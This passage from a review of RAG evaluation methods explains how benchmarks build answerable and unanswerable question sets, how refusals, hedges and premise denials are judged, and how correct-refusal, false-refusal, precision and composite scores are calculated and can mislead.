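- **Content coverage** splits the question into short overlapping pieces and measures how well the best-matching passage covers each one.
- **Answer span** uses a small reading model to compare the most likely answer phrase in any passage with the option "no answer".
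- **Cross-passage evidence** comes from the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that has processed the question and the five most relevant passages together. RINSE measures how far this state lies in the direction that separates sufficient from insufficient cases in other datasets.

These scores tend to rise with the number of passages, so RINSE subtracts the value expected for a set of that size. For question *q* and evidence *E*, the total is

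*s*(*q*, *E*) = Σ [*h*ᵣ(*q*, *E*) − *c*ᵣ(|*E*|) − *μ*ᵣ] / *σ*ᵣ

where the sum is over the three readers, *h*ᵣ is a reader's raw score and *c*ᵣ(|*E*|) is the correction for the number of passages. The last two terms, *μ*ᵣ and *σ*ᵣ, are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected score, which put the readers on one scale. For each dataset tested, the researchers fitted these values without using records from that dataset.

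RINSE averaged 0.837 over the six datasets, compared with 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.746 for the best earlier method. It took 36.5 milliseconds for a typical case on one GPU. Its weakest result was 0.684 on SQuAD 2.0, where Luna scored 0.799.

RINSE's average lead over Luna is partly due to ties among Luna's yes-or-no labels, which RINSE avoids by giving a graded score. Changing the output can make a large difference. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 0.540 to 0.664 when the researchers shortened the prompt and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word. They didn't report graded scores for Luna.

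The lead also depends on IIRC, where RINSE scored 0.926 and Luna 0.813. In the 414 IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE scored 0.773 and Luna 0.774. Using these figures for IIRC would reduce RINSE's average lead from 0.053 to about 0.034. RINSE kept its advantage in similar checks on the other datasets, scoring 0.776 to Luna's 0.709 on HotpotQA pairs with tied word coverage, and 0.835 to 0.730 on MuSiQue pairs in which the answer's text appears on both sides. But each check controls only one cue. In 831 of the 832 NeoQA pairs that matched on the number of supporting passages, the sufficient side still had fewer passages in total.

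As a compromise between labeling and building, Chen, Hua and Xiao also made matched pairs from real search errors. They ran a keyword-based search and a meaning-based search on each question and kept the 3,149 cases in which only one method's top five passages included all the marked evidence. RINSE averaged 0.813 on these pairs and Luna 0.800, a much smaller gap than on the constructed pairs. The search method still partly gives away the label, because always choosing the meaning-based method's passages would score 0.796 on HotpotQA.

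Results on NeoQA make the strongest case for judging whether the evidence is sufficient without first generating an answer. RINSE, which judges the evidence directly, scored 0.773, while four methods that generate an answer and then assess it, for example by the model's confidence, scored between 0.503 and 0.520. NeoQA's events are invented, so the generator could not have memorized them, yet it was just as confident when the evidence was missing. All four methods used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write the answer, and a larger model's confidence might be more informative.

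No single reader worked well on every dataset. The answer-span reader alone scored 0.904 on IIRC but 0.508 on NeoQA, where the remaining articles still contain many phrases that look like answers. On NeoQA, content coverage alone scored 0.799, higher than the full sum. A test that uses only one construction could therefore make a method look much better or worse than it would on other constructions.

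### Questions that the whole collection cannot answer

Matched pairs fix the model's input. A complete RAG system does its own searching, so testing one requires questions that nothing in the collection answers.

Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced UAEval4RAG, a program that writes such questions for any collection. It covers six categories: vague requests, false assumptions, nonsense, requests for an unsupported format such as a photo, unsafe requests, and "out-of-database" questions. Only the last category is purely about missing evidence, and the program builds it in four steps:

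1. It extracts key phrases from the collection.
2. It finds recent news articles about them, which the collection probably lacks.
3. A language model writes a question and answer from each article.
4. The program searches the collection with the question, and a language model checks that none of the retrieved chunks contains an answer.

Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two collections and found that 92% fitted their category. But the automatic check examines only the chunks that the search returns, one at a time, so it could miss an answer that the search didn't find or that requires combining two chunks.

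The categories also differ greatly in difficulty. With the TriviaQA collection, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% of the out-of-database questions but only 17% of the vague ones. Its overall figure of 52.5% therefore depends heavily on the mix of categories and is a poor measure of how it handles missing evidence in particular.

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used UAEval4RAG to write out-of-database questions for two other collections. RAG systems using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 26–39% of them correctly. The paper attributes this to what the models remembered from training, although the collections may also have contained some of the answers.

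They then designed harder questions, each based on two to six chunks of text, at least one of which came from a recent article outside the collection. The same models answered 12–19% of these correctly. That is an improvement, but the models could still answer some questions that were meant to be unanswerable. The date cut-off that Thakur and colleagues use is meant to avoid this problem.

Some of the questions that Liu and colleagues wrote are only partly unanswerable, because the collection has some of the needed facts. A single label fits these questions poorly, since a good reply should answer the parts that the passages cover and decline the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) therefore evaluates each part of a question separately.

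Another approach is to delete the evidence from the whole collection. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) took 400 questions from each of three datasets, removed their marked supporting passages, then let two systems search what was left. The systems still correctly answered 3–4% of the questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, 8–10% from MuSiQue and 16–18% from HotpotQA.

Memory probably explains part of this. But in a separate test without search, the model's accuracy was almost the same on 2WikiMultiHopQA (59.6%) and HotpotQA (59.7%), so memory alone does not easily explain why so many more HotpotQA answers survived the deletion. The HotpotQA collection may well have contained other, unmarked evidence.

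The retrieval failures that Asai and Choi found among "unanswerable" questions cause a similar problem. These failures accounted for 50–74% of such questions in one dataset, according to *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*. If a system finds the answer to one of these questions, the test counts its correct reply as a failure to refuse.

Invented facts do not fully solve the problem either. Glockner and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on four-option NeoQA questions without the articles. It got 24.4% of the questions about lengths of time right, which is about chance, but 53.6% of the multi-hop questions. They found no obvious clue in the wording, and suspect that text written by one language model is easier for a similar model to guess.

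When answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, their wording can differ. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this in a balanced set of 1,188 questions by matching unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning. For example, they matched "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" Even when questions have similar meanings, their wording can still reveal which ones are answerable. Training a classifier on the questions alone would test for this more directly.

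### A checklist for a sound split

Before using a set of sufficient and insufficient cases, a test-maker should check the following:

- **Counterparts:** Give each insufficient case a sufficient partner with the same question or the same passages, and compare scores within these groups.
- **Number, length and order of passages:** Make sure that a program that sees only these features scores about 0.5. Shuffle the passages so that a replacement doesn't always occupy the same position.
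- **Word overlap:** Measure it for individual passages as well as the whole context, and try more than one statistic after adding filler.
- **Question wording:** Train a classifier on the questions alone. If both halves of each pair have the same question, this cue is absent by design.
- **Passage wording:** Train a classifier on the passages alone, keeping passages that appear in its training data out of its test data.
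- **Leftover evidence:** Search the remaining passages, or the entire collection, for the answer and for other ways to derive it. Have people check a sample, including cases where the answer would take several passages to work out.
- **Memory and guessing:** Run every model under test on the questions without any passages, and report how many it gets right.
- **Type of gap:** Record whether the answer itself is missing or only a connecting fact, and report each construction separately.

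## When does a reply count as a correct refusal?

After labeling the questions, researchers label the replies in three ways. They can tell the model to refuse with a fixed code or sentence and look for that wording, search for phrases typical of refusals, or use a response judge, a second language model that reads each reply and assigns it to a class.

### Fixed wording, phrase matching and response judges

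A refusal is easiest to score when the model is told to use fixed wording. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test based on real company queries, gives the example of an instruction to write "Data Unavailable" instead of estimating a missing figure. A program can check for that phrase, but it will miss a model that refuses in its own words. This is why ChatGPT's refusal rates on RGB were much lower when scored by exact wording than when a judge read the replies. The program will also count as a refusal any reply that contains the required words but then answers the question anyway.

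The instruction also tells the model that it may refuse, so the score does not show what the model would do without being told. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test of multi-step questions, avoids this by giving models no instruction about refusing.

Phrase matching allows for more varied wording. Khoeurn and colleagues used a rule with three classes for their Korean policy reports. A reply is a clean refusal if it contains the Korean for "cannot be confirmed" and is shorter than 400 characters. It is a hedge if it contains that phrase but is longer, or if it contains one of seven other phrases about missing information. Anything else is an answer. The rule always gives the same reply the same label, but it labels a long refusal as a hedge, and a refusal that uses none of these phrases as an answer.

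The rule agreed with human reviewers on 67 of 80 verdicts about whether a reply had refused. Those verdicts cover only 20 replies, ten from each of two systems, so they are weaker evidence than verdicts on 80 different replies would be. The rule classed all ten replies from one system as clean refusals and none from the other, so the check provides little evidence about borderline replies. Nobody checked how well the rule distinguishes hedges from answers.

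A response judge can recognize a refusal in any wording, but it is not necessarily better than a list of phrases. The model that Khoeurn and colleagues used to grade answers also recorded, yes or no, whether each response was a refusal, and it matched the reviewers on only 45 of the same 80 verdicts. Judges can also malfunction. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) found during trial runs for a comparison of commercial RAG products that their refusal classifier was silently failing, and that its fallback would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer.

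Research on refusals of harmful requests has found a clearer advantage for trained classifiers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human annotators on 90.0% of replies and a classifier on 96.3%, counting only replies on which the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators disagreed on replies that asked for clarification, gave partial help after stating a limitation, or corrected the question's premise. Similar replies cause most of the scoring problems in tests where evidence is missing.

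### Replies that decline and then answer

Thakur and colleagues wrote a judge prompt with worked examples about invented *Minecraft* items. In one, the question is how many hearts a frosted beetroot pie restores. The reply notes that the context does not mention the pie, then estimates 3 hearts from similar foods. The judge must label this an answer because it gives the user an unsupported number.

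A reply can include extra information and still be a refusal. In another example, a reply declines to give the health of a "glow lichen golem" and adds that iron golems have 100 health. This is still a refusal because the reply doesn't present 100 as the glow lichen golem's health. But if a reply gives the attack cooldown of one skeleton and adds that the skeleton in the question "most likely shares it", the judge must label it an answer.

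Xie, Sun and colleagues also count a reply as an answer if it expresses doubt but then treats the question as valid. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out tasks, gives an agent credit for abstaining if it blocks the problematic step but completes the safe parts of the task. The two rules are compatible because the safe parts don't depend on what made the other step a problem, whereas the estimate for the pie depends entirely on the missing fact.

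Some researchers put partial abstentions in a separate class. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, labeled 300 replies by hand as full, partial or no abstention to check their judge, and settled disagreements by discussion.

### Hedged answers

In a hedge, the model says that the evidence is missing but still gives related information. For example, Khoeurn and colleagues wrote a question asking for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for its demand-responsive bus service. Their system replied that the material did not state the figure, then described the city's subsidies for ordinary city and rural buses in 2019 and 2020.

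Whether this reply counts as a refusal depends on the rule. Under the *Minecraft* prompt it arguably does, because it never presents the older subsidies as the 2024 budget. Khoeurn and colleagues classify it separately from refusals, arguing that another year's figure could mislead a policy reader as badly as a confident error.

Whether hedges count as refusals can determine the result. In each of three runs on ten unanswerable questions, one system gave no clean refusals, seven to nine hedges and one to three answers. Its correct-refusal rate is 0% if hedges count as answers and 70–90% if they count as refusals. Neither figure describes the system well, so evaluators should report hedges separately when there are many.

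People also find these replies hard to rate. One reviewer misread the refusal item, rating whether a refusal would be appropriate instead of whether the reply had refused, and had to rate those questions again. On the second pass, the reviewer gave three replies full or partial marks for correctness but also recorded that they had not refused correctly.

### Refusals for the wrong reason

One question in HopRefusalBench asks which country will host the 2050 edition of the sports competition that Cuba first entered in 1900. The competition is the Olympics, and nobody yet knows the 2050 host. Xie, Sun and colleagues count a refusal as correct only if it gives the intended reason, which here is that the host is unknown. They put other refusals into three classes, which would apply to this question as follows:

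- **Stopping too early:** the model says that it cannot tell which competition Cuba entered.
- **Wrong reason:** the model gives some other specific but mistaken objection, such as that the Olympics have ended for good.
- **Vague reason:** the model says only that it lacks enough information.

Under the prompt that Thakur and colleagues use, any of these replies would pass as a refusal, whatever reason it gives. Ignoring the reason is simpler and may make little difference to the scores. In HopRefusalBench, 84.7% to 98.4% of refusals, depending on the model, gave the intended reason when the model could search. The reason matters more if a user or a system acts on it. If the reason is wrong, a user may look for the wrong document, and a system that searches again may base its next query on the wrong gap.

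### Premise denials

A premise denial is a reply that asserts, without support, that something named in the question does not exist. In the copper horse armor example, Qwen3 32B denied that the item existed and gave the value for golden horse armor instead. Gemma 4 31B replied that it would need to know whether the item existed. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no search, made up a value of 8.

Thakur and colleagues class these replies as a refusal, a premise denial and an answer. They separate refusals from premise denials by whether the reply expresses doubt that something exists or denies that it does. Saying that one would need to know whether a "sculk lantern" exists is a refusal, while asking what the user means, "as that block does not exist", is a premise denial. They do not count denials as correct refusals, even if the denial was true on the date of the documents, because the model's sources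 cannot establish what exists when the user asks.

One could object that the prompt did not warn the models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge, and Thakur and colleagues have not tested whether a warning would reduce denials. A denial can also be the right reply. HopRefusalBench includes a question about the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*, and a model should deny that Isaac Newton had one. A judge that is given only the question and the reply, like the *Minecraft* judge, can't tell a justified denial from an unjustified one. The method works for *Minecraft* because every item in that benchmark's questions exists.

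Thakur and colleagues repeated their analysis with denials counted as refusals to see how much the rule matters. They tested 27 models in 40 set-ups, with some models tested both with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the reply).

| | Denials not counted as refusals | Denials counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correct-refusal rate without search | 17.1% | 49.5% |
| Mean rate with one search | 56.4% | 70.2% |
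| Mean rate with repeated searches | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| One search compared with none | Significantly higher in 38 of 40 set-ups | Significantly higher in 32 of 40 |
| Repeated searches compared with one | Significantly lower in 30 of 40 | Significantly lower in 22 of 40 |
| Thinking, without search | Significantly lower in 8 of 13 models, higher in none | Significantly lower in 3 of 13, higher in 5 |
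| Release date, with one search | No significant association | Newer models score higher (correlation 0.47) |

The findings about retrieval hold under both rules, but the findings about thinking and release date do not. When denials count as refusals, thinking no longer appears harmful and newer models appear better at refusing. This is probably because newer model families deny premises more often. For example, with one search and denials not counted, Cohere's Command A refused 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 family refused only 35.1%. Counting denials raises these rates to 72.0% and 73.9%, which hides the large difference in how often the models reply that they don't know.

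### How well do judges agree with people?

The *Minecraft* judge, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 replies. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 88% to 99%. The annotators agreed less well with each other, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

Most of the disputes were over nine replies that gave the refusal sentence required by the prompt and then denied the premise. At least two annotators classed seven of them as denials. Two other judge models relabeled 1,008 replies and agreed with Gemma on 92.8% and 86.8% of them. They often labeled replies that refuse and then deny the premise as refusals, so a different judge would probably have produced higher refusal rates for the models that deny premises most.

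In HopRefusalBench, the judge, GLM-5.1, agreed with one human reviewer on 75 of 86 behavior labels, or 87.2%. This rate isn't directly comparable with Gemma's, because GLM-5.1 had to choose among five classes instead of three. The published precision and recall figures imply that it found 27 of the reviewer's 31 correct refusals and labeled 34 replies as answers, compared with the reviewer's 30. Reported rates of correct refusal may therefore be slightly too low. The judge was much less reliable on reasons, recognizing only 6 of the 11 replies in which the model had stopped too early.

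The sample also leaves out three replies whose questions the reviewer considered invalid. For EnterpriseRAG, Miao and colleagues report 88% agreement on 150 samples, but those samples also covered other behavior, such as noticing that documents conflict.

### Should a correct answer without support count?

Suppose a user asks who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, and the retrieved biography of Shakespeare mentions only *Hamlet*. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses this example and treats the reply "William Shakespeare" as a failure because the user cannot check the answer against the sources, the model's memory will sometimes be wrong, and answering from memory defeats the purpose of a system meant to work from documents. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) also lists overreliance on parametric knowledge as an error,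 even when that knowledge is factual.

Joren and colleagues count a right answer as correct even when the context is insufficient. They point out that every model they tested answered some questions correctly without sufficient context, so a system that always refused in such cases would lose accuracy.

The better rule depends on the use, as does the choice between a combined and a context-only policy. The lenient rule suits a general assistant, and the strict one suits an auditor or policy researcher, who has to find a source before relying on a figure.

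A buyer comparing RAG products also has reason to prefer the strict rule, since the lenient one gives a product credit for what its language model memorized. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026), three models correctly answered 31–78% of the questions in standard benchmarks without any context.

The strict rule needs more accurate labels than the lenient one. If an autorater wrongly marks a context as insufficient, as Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to have done for many MuSiQue questions, a model that reasons correctly from the passages will count as breaking the rule. The strict rule therefore works best on questions where someone has checked that the answer is missing from the passages.

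### Knowledge-gap canaries

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires call such questions knowledge-gap canaries. They took 1,000 short factual questions from the public dataset SimpleQA-Verified, collected one web document for each, and loaded the same documents into three commercial RAG products. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions as canaries and counted any answer, right or wrong, as a violation. They asked each canary three times, which gave 54 trials per product.

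| Product and underlying model | Trials answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 9 (16.7%) | 6 | 3 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 12 (22.2%) | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 53 (98.1%) | 33 | 20 |

All three researchers are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which sells the product with the fewest violations. They disclose this and have released their logs. They also say its lead over OpenAI's product is not meaningful, because CustomGPT.ai had violations on three of 18 questions and OpenAI had them on four. CustomGPT.ai did not come first on their main score, which penalizes wrong answers and violations. It also refused 11.1% of all questions, compared with 3.3% for OpenAI and 0.2% for Gemini, so its low violation rate may come partly from refusing more often in general.

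The gap between Gemini and the other two is too large to be chance, even though repeating a question three times adds little independent evidence. Its cause is less clear because the products differ in their language models, search methods and instructions. OpenAI and Gemini received a message telling them to rely on the documents and explaining how to decline, while CustomGPT.ai's platform did not accept one and used its own project settings. Gemini answered almost every canary despite this instruction, which makes its result more striking.

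The check on the canaries may also have been incomplete. By the paper's description, the researchers inferred that an answer was missing from the whole collection because it was missing from the question's own document. Another of the 1,000 documents could contain it, though this seems unlikely for most of these questions.

The results give some support to both sides of the dispute. If only wrong answers counted as failures, the rates would be 6% for CustomGPT.ai, 11% for OpenAI and 37% for Gemini, a much smaller gap than the one between their violation rates. But across the three products, only 45 of the 74 unsupported answers (61%) were right, whereas at least 97% of each product's answers on the full question set were right. A user who cannot tell which answers lack support would therefore trust those answers far too much.

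According to do Rosario and colleagues, a product that answers canaries from memory is likely to invent answers when its documents are private, because the model would then have no correct answer to recall. They did not test this. A model might answer a public question because it is fairly confident and still refuse one about an unfamiliar contract. Questions about facts newer than the model's training, such as those about copper horse armor, are a more direct test.

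## How are correct-refusal and false-refusal rates calculated?

To calculate refusal rates, researchers label each question as having sufficient or insufficient evidence, class each reply as correct, wrong or a refusal, and then count. The main choice is which questions or replies to include in the denominator.

Consider an invented test of 100 questions. The table gives the number of replies of each kind and a symbol for each count.

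| Evidence | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | *C*ₛ = 45 | *W*ₛ = 9 | *R*ₛ = 6 | 60 |
| Insufficient | *C*ᵢ = 8 | *W*ᵢ = 14 | *R*ᵢ = 18 | 40 |

The eight correct answers in the second row are unsupported correct answers. The main measures follow from these six counts.

| Measure | Formula | Denominator in words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-refusal rate, or refusal recall | *R*ᵢ / (*C*ᵢ + *W*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ) | All questions with insufficient evidence | 18/40 = 45% |
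| Missed-refusal rate | (*C*ᵢ + *W*ᵢ) / (*C*ᵢ + *W*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ) | All questions with insufficient evidence | 22/40 = 55% |
| False-refusal rate | *R*ₛ / (*C*ₛ + *W*ₛ + *R*ₛ) | All questions with sufficient evidence | 6/60 = 10% |
| Refusal precision | *R*ᵢ / (*R*ₛ + *R*ᵢ) | All refusals | 18/24 = 75% |
| Refusal F1 | 2*R*ᵢ / [(*R*ₛ + *R*ᵢ) + (*C*ᵢ + *W*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ)] | All refusals plus all questions with insufficient evidence | 36/64 = 0.56 |
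| Coverage | (*C*ₛ + *W*ₛ + *C*ᵢ + *W*ᵢ) / *N* | All *N* questions | 76/100 = 76% |
| Selective accuracy | (*C*ₛ + *C*ᵢ) / (*C*ₛ + *W*ₛ + *C*ᵢ + *W*ᵢ) | All answered questions | 53/76 = 69.7% |
| Accuracy over all questions | (*C*ₛ + *C*ᵢ) / *N* | All *N* questions | 53/100 = 53% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is low if either of them is low.

Accuracy over all questions never counts a refusal as correct. Wen and colleagues list a version they call abstention accuracy, which adds the 18 correct refusals to the 45 correct answers on sufficient evidence, for a score of 63%. Their scheme counts every answer to a question that calls for refusal as incorrect, including the eight unsupported correct answers. Counting those eight as correct would raise the score to 71%. Their scheme also lowers selective accuracy from 69.7% to 45/76, or 59.2%.

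Studies differ in how they count a model's failure to produce a final answer. In Thakur and colleagues' study, 1.9% of outputs reached the length limit without a final answer. They exclude these outputs from their refusal rates but score them 0 for accuracy. *REMem* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, counts a failure to produce an answer as a refusal, so a system that often returned nothing would look cautious.

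### How the mix of questions changes the results

Suppose 90% of 1,000 questions now have sufficient evidence, and the model behaves as before within each group. Of the 900 questions with sufficient evidence, it answers 675 correctly and 135 incorrectly, and refuses 90. Of the 100 with insufficient evidence, it answers 20 correctly and 35 incorrectly, and refuses 45.

The correct-refusal rate stays at 45% and the false-refusal rate at 10%, but selective accuracy rises from 69.7% to 80.3% and coverage from 76% to 86.5%. Refusal precision falls from 75% to 33%, and F1 from 0.56 to 0.38. The model would seem to have improved or become much worse, depending on whether a reader saw only selective accuracy or only refusal precision.

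Selective accuracy rises because the model's answers are right 83.3% of the time when the evidence is sufficient and 36.4% of the time when it isn't, and the new test has fewer questions of the second kind. Precision falls because there are more questions that the model can wrongly refuse. If *m* is the share of questions with insufficient evidence, *r* the correct-refusal rate and *f* the false-refusal rate, then

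precision = *mr* / [*mr* + (1 − *m*)*f*]

The share of questions that call for refusal varies widely between tests. Do Rosario and colleagues used 1,000 questions, of which 18 (1.8%) were canaries. In one test from *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, by Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), 79.3% of the questions called for refusal.

The Korean policy test by Khoeurn and colleagues has 90 answerable questions and 10 unanswerable ones. In one run, a system refused all 10 unanswerable questions, a correct-refusal rate of 100%, and 18 of the answerable ones, a false-refusal rate of 20%. Only 10 of its 28 refusals were correct, so its precision was 36%. If half the questions were unanswerable, the same two rates would give a precision of 83%.

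Song and colleagues' results show how the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions can reverse a ranking of models. Song and colleagues gave models the top five passages for questions from three datasets and averaged two F1 scores, one for refusing unanswerable questions and one for attempting answerable ones. Some models never refused, and some always refused.

| Dataset | Unanswerable questions | Score for never refusing | Score for always refusing |
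|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 35.7% | 39.15 | 26.28 |
| QAMPARI | 70.5% | 22.78 | 41.35 |
| ELI5 | 79.3% | 17.15 | 44.23 |

A model that never refuses scores higher on ASQA than one that always refuses, while the reverse is true on the other two, although neither policy requires reading the passages. The share of answerable questions in these tests also depends on the search. Song and colleagues label a question answerable if the passages support at least one claim in the reference answer, so a better search would make more questions answerable. A model's refusal precision would then fall even if it still refused the same fraction of answerable questions and the same fraction of unanswerable ones.

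Precision, F1, coverage and selective accuracy are therefore comparable only between systems tested on the same mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The correct-refusal and false-refusal rates are better for comparing results from different benchmarks because they don't depend on that mix, though they can still differ if one benchmark has harder questions.

Some researchers instead fix the proportion of unanswerable questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of training methods, randomly drops questions until the answerable and unanswerable groups are the same size. This makes precision comparable across its datasets, but the resulting precision applies to a product only if half of the questions it receives are unanswerable.

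Kirichenko and colleagues use the correct-refusal rate as AbstentionBench's main score and give less attention to precision because it was generally high. Precision may be lower in a product where nearly every question is answerable, since even a low false-refusal rate could produce more false refusals than correct ones.

A realistic mix may include too few insufficient questions to measure the correct-refusal rate precisely. The Korean system, for example, refused ten out of ten, which gives a 95% interval of 72% to 100%. A test-maker can include more insufficient questions than users would ask, measure *r* and *f*, and then put the product's real value of *m* into the formula.

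### How do always refusing and always answering score?

A useful way to check any measure is to apply it to a system that ignores the evidence. The next table compares the invented model with a system that refuses every question and one that answers every question. It assumes that the system that always answers is right on 50 of the 60 questions with sufficient evidence and 10 of the 40 with insufficient evidence.

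| Measure | Invented model | Always refuses | Always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-refusal rate | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Missed-refusal rate | 55% | 0% | 100% |
| False-refusal rate | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Refusal precision | 75% | 40% | Undefined |
| Refusal F1 | 0.563 | 0.571 | 0 |
| Coverage | 76% | 0% | 100% |
| Selective accuracy | 69.7% | Undefined | 60% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 53% | 0% | 60% |
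| Abstention accuracy (unsupported answers count as wrong) | 63% | 40% | 50% |

Always refusing scores slightly higher on F1 than the invented model, and always answering scores higher on accuracy over all questions. The invented model has the highest abstention accuracy here, but always refusing would score higher if enough of the test questions had insufficient evidence.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, without any retrieved passages. Each question had two versions, one with the correct option and one with a wrong option in its place, and the model could always choose "I abstain from answering". ChatGPT Astra had the best F1 (0.618) and the best abstention accuracy (0.541), but it abstained on 63.0% of the questions that included the correct option. A program that always abstained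 would have had an F1 of 0.667, higher than any of the eight models, and an abstention accuracy of 0.50, higher than every model except Astra.

Evaluators need to report at least two numbers, one for unanswerable questions and one for answerable ones. In the *Minecraft* tests by Thakur and colleagues, for example, one model correctly refused 89.3% of unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones.

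These two rates do not measure whether the answers are correct. If all 45 correct answers to the sufficient questions became wrong, neither rate would change. A third number, the share of sufficient questions answered correctly, does measure this (75% for the invented model). Thakur and colleagues report a measure of each kind.

Refusal precision and recall are another possible pair of metrics. In *REMem*, a rival memory system called Graphiti refused 954 times, with 38.9% precision and 83.6% recall. The new system refused 344 times, with 73.3% precision and 56.8% recall. These figures imply about 583 false refusals for Graphiti and 92 for the new system. Calculating the false-refusal rate also requires the number of answerable questions.

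### One name for different measures

Papers often use the same name for different calculations. In RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues count a refusal towards "refusal accuracy" only if the model also gives the right reason, so this figure can be lower than the correct-refusal rate. GPT-4o refused 88.4% of the unanswerable questions in their single-document test but gave the right reason in only 54.1% of its refusals, so its refusal accuracy was about 48%. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that process images, uses "unanswerable accuracy" for the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, whatever its reason.

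"Abstention rate" has at least two meanings. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) it is the correct-refusal rate, which would be 45% for the invented model. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) and *Twin Worlds* (2026) it is the share of all questions that the model refuses, which would be 24%. A higher rate is better under the first definition but not necessarily under the second.

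The "Answerable Attempt Rate" of Thakur and colleagues is the share of answerable questions that the model attempts. It equals 100% minus the false-refusal rate, so the invented model would score 90%. Wrong answers and premise denials both count as attempts, so a model that denied the premise of every answerable question would score 100%.

The most confusing case is "abstention recall", which Wilcox and colleagues define as

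*R*ᵢ / (*W*ₛ + *C*ᵢ + *W*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ)

The extra term *W*ₛ penalizes wrong answers to answerable questions, so the invented model's recall falls from 18/40 (45%) to 18/49 (36.7%) even though it refuses the same questions.

Wilcox and colleagues took this formula from the survey by Wen and colleagues, which cites *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024). That paper has no fixed labels for sufficient evidence. Under its rule, a model should abstain whenever its own answer would be wrong, so every wrong answer is a missed refusal and belongs in the denominator.

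With fixed labels, the formula can penalize a model whether it answers or refuses. If the evidence is sufficient but the model would misread it, answering lowers the model's recall, and refusing lowers its precision because the question is labeled as one it should answer.

F1 scores vary even more. The same 100 invented replies can produce four different values:

- **0.56** if success means refusing when the evidence is insufficient, as in the formula above.
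- **0.49** with the recall formula that Wilcox and colleagues use.
- **0.66** in *Twin Worlds*, where success means answering an answerable question correctly. Precision is then 45 out of 76 answers, and recall is 45 out of 60 answerable questions.
- **0.71** in *SAGE-QA* (2026), an evaluation on SQuAD 2.0. Success again means a correct answer to an answerable question, but wrong answers to such questions lower only recall, whereas in *Twin Worlds* they lower both precision and recall.

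*SAGE-QA* also reports a "false negative rate" that covers both refusals and wrong answers on answerable questions. For the invented model, this rate would be 25%, compared with a false-refusal rate of 10%. If a paper publishes all six counts from the first table, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

### Composite scores

A composite score combines performance on both groups into one number, which makes systems easier to rank but hides how well they did on each group. Muhamed and colleagues average answer accuracy and refusal accuracy into a Calibrated Refusal Score. *Dr. No* uses the harmonic mean of the equivalent figures. For the invented model's 75% and 45%, the ordinary average is 60% and the harmonic mean is 56%. The harmonic mean is 0 for a system that always refuses or always answers, while the ordinary average is 50% for one that always refuses, if the scoring ignores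 the reason for refusing.

Combining answer quality and refusal accuracy with an ordinary average or a harmonic mean can change which model ranks higher. On RefusalBench's multi-document questions, Amazon's Nova-Premier scored 68.0% for answer quality and 27.9% for refusal accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.4% and 47.4%. Nova-Premier has the higher ordinary average (48.0% to 44.9%), but DeepSeek-R1 has the higher harmonic mean (44.8% to 39.6%). Neither average shows that Nova-Premier is much better at answering and DeepSeek-R1 much better at refusing.

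Another option is to subtract the false-refusal rate from the correct-refusal rate. This gives 35 percentage points for the invented model and 0 for any system that always refuses or always answers. Wilcox and colleagues report this difference for each model. On average, the models abstained only 5.05 points more often when the correct option was removed. But the difference doesn't measure how cautious a model is overall. It was 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, although Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions that included the correct option and Fable on only 36.1%.

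*Dr. No* reports a dual accuracy score for one benchmark with matched pairs. A system gets credit only when it handles both versions of a question correctly, as in MuSiQue's paired scoring. A low score does not show which version the system got wrong.

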